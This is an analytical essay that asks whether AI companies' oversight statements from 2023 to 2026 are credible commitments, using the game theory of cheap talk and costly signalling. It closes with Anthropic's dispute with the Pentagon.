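# Judging whether AI companies' statements on oversight are credible commitments or cheap talk

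## What AI companies have said about oversight, and what kinds of statement these are

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks for users. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Since 2023 the leaders of these companies have said repeatedly that outsiders should be able to inspect their work, test it or even slow it down. How far anyone can rely on such a statement depends first on what kind of statement it is, because a chief executive can support the idea of an inspectorate without promising to admit inspectors.

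Oversight here means outside scrutiny of a company's work through inspection, testing, audit, licensing or limits on the pace of development. It involves two powers, the power to examine a company's work and the power to stop it. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or checks its safety practices, usually has only the first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers can spot flaws before release, but somebody also has to make fixing them mandatory.

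A safety framework is a company's own published rules for testing its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for responding when a model crosses a threshold. The company can rewrite these rules, so a framework is not oversight in itself, but it does give outsiders a text to hold the company to.

### The statements from 2023 to 2026

On 22 May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They compared superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than a human-level system, to nuclear energy, and proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any project above some threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require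 audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested a collective limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. As a first step, they wrote, companies "could voluntarily agree" to adopt parts of such a regime, but they did not say that OpenAI would. They wanted no licences or audits for models below the threshold, and they judged the risks of the systems then on the market to be about as large as those of other internet technologies.

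Two months later, on 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items. Those closest to oversight are red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with the help of independent experts, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. None of the items gives outsiders the power to stop a release. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies did not explain how the results of red-teaming would affect the decision to release a model.

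Safety frameworks came next. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. At an AI summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Among them were Amazon, Google, Mistral AI in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

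By the summer of 2026, AI company leaders were asking for regulators. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the largest models undergo mandatory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He modeled the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and wanted the government to have the power to block a release.

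Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the United States set up a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain for the Council on Foreign Relations, FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers, funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposed body would first choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that reached the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether it was closed or openly released. Developers would then voluntarily share such models with the body "up to 30 days before release". The body, together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, would test them for cyber and biological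 dangers and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. If the situation looked serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

Some of these terms are loose. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum review period but no minimum, so a developer who handed over a model two days before launch would comply. The industry would provide most of the funding, and the companies being tested would be consulted on the first tests, though Hassabis wanted the body to develop its own undisclosed tests later. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he added that independent members would hold a majority on the board, that the other main lab leaders agreed "at a high level", and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The essay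 itself includes no date and no statement of what Google DeepMind would do if nobody set the body up.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared the plans two days later. By then Altman had cited the IAEA again, in the *Financial Times*, this time to propose a US-led international forum. The three men agreed that outsiders should test the few most powerful models. They disagreed about who should make the final decision, which matters most to a company.

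The statements on slowing down came in autumn 2026. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea within hours. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord on auditing and controls. In November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation.

### Six kinds of statement

These statements differ in what they commit the speaker to. The table sorts them on that basis, with an example of each.

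| Kind of statement | What it commits the speaker to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Nothing; the speaker may change their mind | OpenAI, May 2023: "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA" |
| Proposal that others should act | Nothing, except perhaps support if the others do act | Hassabis, July 2026, on the United States: "It could establish a new Standards Body" |
| Stated intention | An aim, which the speaker can miss or drop without breaking their word | Amodei, November 2026, on Anthropic's first voluntary measures: "steps which we hope to formalize over time" |
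| Conditional pledge | An act, once some condition holds | Amodei, November 2026, on whether AI can be safe: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" |
| Unconditional promise | An act, whatever anyone else does | Amodei, September 2026: "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now" |
| Signed undertaking | Whatever is in a text that the company has put its name to | White House accord, September 2026, as Basu quotes it: "four layers of controls and auditing" |

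Each row up to the unconditional promise is a stronger commitment than the one before. A signature doesn't fit this order. It gives the public a fixed text and a list of names, and it may embarrass a company that backs out, but it does not make a vague text precise or a voluntary one compulsory. A clear promise from one company can therefore be a stronger commitment than a vague document with six signatures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", a fair description of a document with no legal force.

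The conditional pledge in the table, from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), applies if Anthropic stops believing it can build AI safely. This is unusual, because such pledges usually depend on a move by rivals, governments or both, which outsiders can at least observe. Nobody outside Anthropic can see its belief change, so in practice the pledge is worth little more than a stated intention.

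A single document can also contain several kinds of statement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps for slowing down: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. He promised only the first, unconditionally, and left the slowdown itself as a proposal. He wrote that the second step needs the whole industry and, in part, government support, and that the third is a matter for states.

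The verb a company chooses is a poor guide to how firmly it has committed itself. The 2023 White House text uses "commit" in nearly every item, but says only that companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers the same ground. A more useful test is what the company would have to do immediately if nobody else acted. OpenAI's 2023 statement and Hassabis's essay would require nothing, while Amodei's September essay would require Anthropic to let the evaluators in.

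### Proposals reported as promises

News coverage often loses these distinctions, especially in headlines. On 13 September 2026 Axios published Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Berkowitz was more careful in the first sentence, writing that the four biggest labs had come to "endorse a slower development pace", which they could do without having slowed down. The next day TheWrap, an entertainment trade publication, gave the web page for Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, the title "Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Slowing Down AI Progress", as if the slowdown had begun. But Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

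The word "pledge" is similarly confusing. Under a headline about safety pledges, Rubio-Licht listed talks between companies about a standards body, OpenAI's support for a bill in the House of Representatives, Elon Musk's call for companies to test one another's models, and Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. The first three are discussions and proposals. Amodei's plan included a promise, but the article calls it a "pitch", so the confusion can also make a company look less committed than it is.

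Other reporters preserved this distinction. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), mentions only a hint. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the plans they had proposed depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. These few stories from one week are not a survey of the press, but someone who read only the headlines that week could easily have concluded that the companies had already slowed down.

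### Sincerity, later incentives and performance

When a statement is a promise, people tend to confuse three questions about it: whether the speaker meant it, whether the speaker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, and whether the speaker kept it. Each question concerns a different moment and needs different evidence. Outsiders can only infer sincerity, for instance from what the speaker gave up by making the promise. Later incentives depend on money, competition and law. Performance can be checked against the record, but only after enough time has passed for there to be one.

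Whether a promise is sincere and whether the company will keep it can easily have different answers. An executive may make a promise sincerely and find a year later that keeping it would mean losing the company's lead, or the executive's successor may never have cared for it. Huamani and Chan named the pressures at work in September 2026: competition at home and with China, a White House unwilling to lose ground, and two companies' prospective stock market listings. A company that never meant its promise may still keep it, because a law or an attentive public means that breaking it would harm the company.

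Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, separates the questions better than most critics do. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. His objection, which doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty, is that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. That was about a month after Amodei's promise, and it counts in Anthropic's favour. But keeping the promise so far does not settle the question of incentives, because it does not show whether Anthropic will maintain the access after a finding that would delay an important product.

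Of the three questions, only the one about sincerity applies to opinions and proposals, because the speaker has not committed to doing anything. Much of the argument about whether AI executives "really mean it" concerns statements of this sort, and even if the executives were known to be sincere, their companies would still be free to do as they like.

These answers matter to a government choosing between legislation and the companies' word. Legislation has drawbacks, including some that Amodei himself set out: regulators often lack the information they need, and rules written too early can burden companies while missing the real dangers. If a company will have good reason to keep its promise anyway, a law adds little and the government can wait. If the company is sincere but competition pushes it to break its promise, a law that binds all its rivals at once removes much of the temptation,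 and the company ought to welcome it. If the company was never sincere, the government has to rely entirely on compulsion. A legislator therefore needs to know more about a company's future incentives than about its chief executive's sincerity, and the record of past promises is some of the best evidence of how such incentives affect what companies do.

Governments have tended to accept voluntary commitments from companies first and leave legislation for later. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". In May 2024, for its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory rules, citing a Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release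 access they had agreed to at an earlier summit. The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". According to Basu, the 2026 accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures and referred only vaguely to later laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

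Some statements are requests for regulation rather than promises by the company. Hassabis and Amodei, for example, both asked the United States to create a body with the power to keep an unsafe model off the market. A government that delays legislation because of those requests is relying on a promise that neither man made.

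## Cheap talk: what a statement that costs nothing can convey

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable (Farrell and Rabin 1996, *Cheap Talk*). The speaker gives up nothing by sending such a message, stays free to act otherwise, and says something that nobody can check at the time. In everyday speech the term suggests that the speaker doesn't mean it, but cheap talk in the economists' sense may still be true. OpenAI's 2023 remark about the IAEA was cheap talk in this sense, though it may have been exactly what the founders believed.

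Cheap talk can inform listeners because they act on what they believe, and their actions matter to the speaker. Farrell and Rabin's example is a firm that is hiring Sally for one of two jobs. An able person would find the easy job boring, and a less able person would find the demanding one miserable. Sally knows her ability and tells the firm, which believes her because a mistake would hurt them both. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. Her statement is cheap talk in both versions of the example, but in the second she can gain by misleading the firm.

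An AI company and its regulator usually fall somewhere between these two cases. Neither wants a disaster, but the company wants more freedom than the regulator would choose to give it.

### A company, a regulator and a small conflict of interest

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what free messages can convey in this middle ground. In their model a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects both. Let the sender be an AI company that knows how well its safeguards work, a number *t* between 0 (useless) and 1 (fully effective). The receiver is a regulator who knows only that every value of *t* is equally likely. After hearing from the company, the regulator chooses how much latitude to give it, a number *y*. The regulator wants latitude to match the quality of the safeguards, and the company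 wants *b* more than that:

regulator's loss = (*y* − *t*)²

company's loss = (*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The company and the regulator agree that a company with better safeguards should get more latitude. They disagree only about how much, and the regulator knows the size of the gap, *b*. If *b* = 1/20, a company with safeguards at 0.60 wants latitude of 0.65.

Exact reports cannot work here. If the regulator believed every number, the company at 0.60 would report 0.65 and get what it wanted. A regulator who expected this would subtract 0.05 from every report. The company would then add 0.10, and the exaggeration would keep growing.

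Vaguer reports can work. Suppose the company says only "weak" or "strong", with the line between them at some cutoff *c*. The regulator's best response is the midpoint of whichever range it hears: *c*/2 for "weak" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "strong". A company sitting exactly on the cutoff must find the two responses equally good, or companies near the line would switch messages. Since losses grow with the square of the distance, that happens when the latitude it wants, *c* + *b*, lies halfway between them:

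*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 1/20 the cutoff is 0.40, and the regulator gives latitude of 0.20 or 0.70.

The same condition holds at every boundary when there are more than two messages. *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game* (Utgoff, 2005) gives the general formula, which puts boundary number *i* at *i* times the first boundary plus 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*. Each range therefore has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, which is 0.20 here. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with widths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four do not fit, because the upper three would have to be 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 wider than the lowest, and those increases alone add up to 1.20. The company can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages.

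| Message | Quality of the safeguards | Latitude the regulator gives |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Strong | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A company at 0.45, for example, would like latitude of 0.50. Saying "moderate" gets it 0.30, which is 0.20 too little, and saying "strong" gets it 0.73, which is 0.23 too much. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but "strong" overshoots by more than "moderate" falls short, so it truthfully says "moderate".

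A larger conflict leaves room for fewer messages. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives the general rule that *k* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/[2*k*(*k* − 1)], so *b* must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At 1/4 the cutoff in the two-message case reaches zero and communication stops. This happens because a company whose safeguards are worthless gets no latitude if it admits this, whereas a regulator who knows nothing about a company gives it latitude of 1/2. When *b* is above 1/4, the company prefers 1/2 to nothing, so even the worst company tries to pass as average and the regulator has no reason to listen to any company.

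Cheap talk can convey more information when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects mistakes in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. Laboratory evidence also supports the central idea. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports experiments in which senders conveyed less information as their interests moved away from the receivers', but consistently more than the theory predicts. People seem to lie less than would benefit them, though this may not be true of a company whose lawyers and communications staff review every sentence.

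A regulator should treat a very precise claim about safeguards as a rough one, because the company has reason to distort the details. Admissions of weakness deserve more attention than assurances of strength because they are more informative. In the worked example, "weak" places the safeguards within a range 0.13 wide, compared with 0.53 for "strong".

The company is also worse off when it is hard to believe. With three messages, its average loss is about 0.018. If it could prove the quality of its safeguards, its average loss would be only 0.0025, so a company that doesn't yet know how good its safeguards will be has a selfish reason to want credible outside testing. A company that already knows its safeguards are poor may prefer that outsiders can't distinguish them from better ones.

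Two of the model's assumptions matter a good deal when the company builds frontier AI. The first is that the regulator knows *b*, the amount of extra freedom the company wants. A real regulator has to guess it, and it may change when a rival releases a better model. The second is that too much freedom can hurt the company, for instance because an accident would ruin it. If executives would always take more freedom whatever the state of their safeguards, their assurances convey nothing, like Sally's when the demanding job pays better.

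### Would the speaker want to be believed anyway?

In Crawford and Sobel's model, applied here to a company, the company reports a fact about itself. Most oversight statements are instead about what a company will do or accept later. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such statements. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what they said.

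In their simplest case, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and are choosing among several restaurants. Susan names one. She wants Roberto to believe her only if she is really going there, which makes her statement self-signalling. Once he believes her and goes there, she has every reason to go too, which makes it self-committing. Because both conditions hold, Roberto can safely rely on what she says.

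A statement can also pass one test and fail the other. Farrell and Rabin describe two competing firms, one of which proposes to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Suppose both would then keep output low until one cheated. If the firms care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing, because each does best by keeping to it while the other does. But it isn't self-signalling, because a firm that planned to cheat would be just as pleased to see its rival cut back. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued, about a game with the same feature, that a listener should ignore such talk. Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that the talk would often work anyway, and they pointed out that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices with each other.

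A company that would fight inspectors in court could still say "we would welcome international inspection". As long as no inspectorate exists, the company wants governments to believe this, because it gains goodwill among officials, employees and the public without being inspected. Sincere and insincere companies have the same reason to say it, so the statement is not self-signalling.

That verdict depends on what the listener can do next. If a government had inspectors ready and promptly sent them in, an insincere company would regret its statement. The same words therefore become more informative as the creation of an inspectorate gets closer. OpenAI made its 2023 statement when no such body existed or was likely to exist soon, which is when an outsider could learn least from it.

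Whether the sentence is self-committing depends mostly on whether the inspectors would also visit the company's rivals. If governments believe the sentence and set up an inspectorate for every frontier company, a company that fears losing ground to careless rivals may prefer this to no inspection at all, and would then have reason to cooperate. If the inspectors would visit only that company, governments' belief does nothing to reduce the harm from delays, leaked secrets or embarrassing findings. This helps explain why companies so often attach conditions about their rivals to such statements. "Welcome" is also a weak verb for a commitment because it describes an attitude, and a company can welcome inspection in principle while objecting to every inspectorate that anyone proposes.

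Ignoring everything companies say would be a mistake. In theory, listeners can always treat cheap talk as noise, and if they do, speakers have no reason to make it informative. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when the parties share a language and an interest. They argue that people start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The same question is useful for judging a company's statement on oversight.

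### Whether free statements bring regulation closer or put it off

A statement that reveals little about the speaker can still change what other people do. It can help companies with a shared goal coordinate. If several companies would accept any common format for reporting incidents as long as everyone used it, one company's announcement may be enough to settle the format, much as Susan's remark settles the choice of restaurant. It also gives critics a standard to cite. For example, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on them.

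Cheap talk may also change what legislators and voters think possible. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford describes voluntary commitments as a normal stage on the way to law. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and federal rules were later based on those practices. A practice that companies have already tried gives legislators some evidence that a rule requiring it would work, and once it is common, courts may use it to judge whether a company was negligent. This is a good argument for adopting practices but a weaker one for making statements, because a company that has only said it favours inspection has not shown how inspection would work.

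Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, asked whether people become more or less willing to support a law once companies announce that they are adopting the practice it would require, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. In two studies, they found that an announcement can increase support, though the effect varied with people's politics. They suggested that legislators could use corporate endorsements when informing the public.

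The opposing worry is that voluntary action reduces the pressure for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that often demand stricter rules. They asked participants whether they supported measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging, described voluntary steps by industry, and then asked again. The steps were either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or only half took part. Relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when the whole industry joined.

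Malhotra (2019), summarising the work for Stanford's business school, reported simulations based on it in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry took shallow measures, and 4% when it took deep ones. Most of the political benefit therefore came from getting every company to join, and comparatively little from taking deeper measures. This is troubling because the AI industry's joint documents, such as the Seoul commitments and the 2026 White House accord, have many signatories and modest contents. But packaging is very different from frontier AI, and Malhotra and colleagues described changes in what companies do, so a bare statement of support for oversight might have a smaller effect.

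There is also a theoretical reason to expect delay. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled the contest between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to preempt public rules. In the journal version, they found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. How much a delay matters depends on the technology. Wildeford, who broadly favours voluntary commitments, worries that AI may not allow the decades that aviation had to turn habits into rules.

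Both sets of experimental results can hold at once, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. An industry that announces voluntary audits may increase support for a law requiring them and reduce support for a licensing regime. Whether that is progress depends on whether the audits are enough.

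Dates alone will not show which effect pledges have in AI. Without the pledge, a law that arrives three years after it might have come sooner or never. The British government's evasive answer about mandatory rules after the Seoul summit looks like delay, but ministers may have had no plans to legislate anyway. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they show the White House accord to a randomly chosen group of legislators, then ask that group and a group that hasn't seen it about a law that makes its terms compulsory and about a stricter one.

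The most useful evidence about a single company comes when a legislator introduces a bill. If the company made its statement to bring regulation closer, it should support a bill that turns its own proposal into law, and keep supporting it after press attention fades. If it objects to the details of each new bill, or asks for a weak national law that would override stronger state ones, it was more likely trying to delay regulation. Some objections will be reasonable because bills can be badly drafted, so it matters whether the company offers wording it would accept. Companies can also let a trade association oppose bills for them, so the association's letters to legislators are worth reading alongside the chief executive's essays.

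## Costly signals: what a company gives up to back its words

A company that supports a bill, turns down a contract or delays a product may be giving something up, and people tend to believe statements that come with a sacrifice. But even a large sacrifice makes a statement believable only if an insincere company would find it harder to bear.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. He showed that education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive ones less, in money, time or effort. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would choose the same amount of education in response to the wages offered, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

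The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose a regulator trusts any AI company that admits inspectors, and being trusted is worth 5 to a company. Admitting them costs a careful company 2, mostly in staff time, but costs a careless company 9, because the inspectors will find problems that delay its products. The careful company would gain 3 and the careless one would lose 4, so only the careful one admits inspectors, and the regulator is right to trust it. Now suppose the careless company negotiates advance notice, a short list of permitted questions and a right to edit the report, which reduces its cost to 4. It would now gain 1 by admitting inspectors, so both companies admit them and the regulator cannot tell from this which one is careful.

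A regulator who noticed this would put less trust in companies that admit inspectors. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and admitting inspectors is worth 5 multiplied by the probability that a company which does so is careful. If every company admitted inspectors, doing so would be worth only 2.5, and careless companies would stop because they give up 4 by doing it. If they all stopped, it would be worth 5 and they would start again. The outcome is stable when a quarter of the careless companies admit inspectors. Four in five of the companies that admit inspectors are then careful, so admitting them is worth exactly 4. The regulator still learns something, but the careful companies gain only 2 instead of 3. They therefore have a selfish reason to want strict terms of inspection, and a company that bargains for loose terms weakens its own signal.

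A cost that is the same for every company doesn't help distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones, however large it is. If inspection cost both companies 3, both would accept it, and if it cost both 6, neither would. Writing about states, Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but not necessarily to an honest one.

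Making a signal more costly can also be wasteful. In Spence's numerical example, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1. An amount of education *y* costs less able workers *y* and able workers half as much. Any educational requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each able worker another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. If the groups are equally large, everyone would be better off without the signal, because the employer would then pay everyone 1.5. Inspections have an advantage over education in this model, because they can find real faults as well as show who was willing to be inspected.

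*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) applies Spence's condition to companies' environmental claims. It contrasts refitting a factory, which takes money the firm can't get back, with publishing a net-zero pledge or endorsing a voluntary framework, which any firm can do. Most of the AI industry's joint statements resemble the pledge.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists used the same idea to explain how governments convince each other that they are willing to fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, which shows how much they already care. They can also tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, which changes what they will want to do later. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*,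 notes that scholars had often confused these two functions, signalling and commitment, before Fearon separated them.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, though he acknowledged that this logic doesn't hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found one reason. Mobilising troops sinks costs, and it also ties hands because it improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. A costly act is therefore good evidence of intentions but not proof.

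Quek (2020) argued in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon had identified only two of the four kinds of costly signal. A sender can bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. Each kind is shown here with an example of how an AI company might use it to back a promise to admit outside evaluators.

| Mechanism | When the company pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
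|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | A non-refundable grant to a public testing institute |
| Tied-hands costs | Later | The company avoids the cost | A contract with a penalty if the company turns evaluators away |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Five years of funding for an evaluator, which the company can't cancel |
| Reducible costs | Now | The company recovers some or all of the cost | Secure rooms and software that are useful only if evaluators come |

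The problem with instalment costs is that the sender may stop paying. The funding in the table is a strong signal only if the company can't cancel it, so it needs a penalty clause or something similar. Reducible costs make the promise easier to keep. One of Quek's examples is a government that builds fallout shelters. The shelters do little to win a war but reduce the losses from fighting one, which makes a threat to fight more believable.

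Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat came with one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
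| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High-cost threats were more believable than costless ones, although the increase for instalment costs was small enough to be due to chance. Low reducible costs also made threats more believable, but low costs of the other three kinds did not, which fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

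The ratings in the "no cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45, though they should be about equal, because a cost of zero is the same whenever it falls due. That gap is wider than the 0.85 that high sunk costs added. The wording of each scenario evidently influenced people too, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, and a regulator may judge a company differently. Still, the result for reducible costs suggests checking whether a company has spent even a modest sum preparing to keep its promise.

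### From states to AI companies

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI, mainly with governments in mind. Its examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models. It lists investment in testing facilities under sunk costs, continuing verification of AI systems under instalment costs, and investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, under reducible costs.

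A public commitment ties a company's hands only if somebody will penalize the company for breaking it. A testing facility is a weak signal if the company needs it to develop products anyway.

One of the report's three case studies compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a document about a model's risks and the tests it had undergone, when it launched GPT-4. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. Imbrie and colleagues considered the lost revenue an instalment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Amodei later said the delay had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. However, nobody can check how well an earlier Claude would have sold, and a delay is no signal to people who don't know that a product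 is ready.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this comparison. The New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded her over *Decoding Intentions* and told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He evidently believed that outsiders' judgements of these signals could damage the company.

Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that companies may think about costs differently from governments, that some signals are unintentional, and that officials can misread a signal if they don't understand the technology. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security. A company that shows outsiders more of its work may have to reveal its secrets or its customers' data.

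Signals can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles that also affect companies. Sums that look large today may look trivial once AI has produced enormous wealth, and decision-makers can change their minds or be replaced. A company's decision to give up $200 million in 2026 may therefore be weak evidence of what it will do in 2030, under new management and with a product worth far more.

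A sender can signal at lower cost by committing early to how it will signal. In the model in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a state that chooses its signal after learning its own resolve needs one costly enough to discourage imitators. A state that commits to a signalling rule beforehand can use the smallest costly action available. Similarly, an AI company could agree, before it trains a model, that outside evaluators will publish their findings whatever they are. The agreement might cost very little, and it would prevent the company from publishing only good results.

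### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon later sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, using an authority it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

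Anthropic lost the contract, and the designation also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* describes lawyers advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Washington Technology, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, which rests on a different statute (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

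Anthropic's fight against the designation is stronger evidence of commitment than its original refusal of the Pentagon's terms. It may not have expected all of this damage when it refused, and losses a company didn't foresee are weak evidence of its commitment. But it then fought the designation for more than six months, when it could see the damage and could have tried to end the dispute by giving way.

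Commercial motives explain only part of Anthropic's behaviour. The refusal probably won it some goodwill among employees and customers, and any supplier might worry about legal liability if its software chose targets without human involvement. These benefits seem small compared with exclusion from defence work and the risk of losing other customers. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), so at least one rival considered the business worth having.

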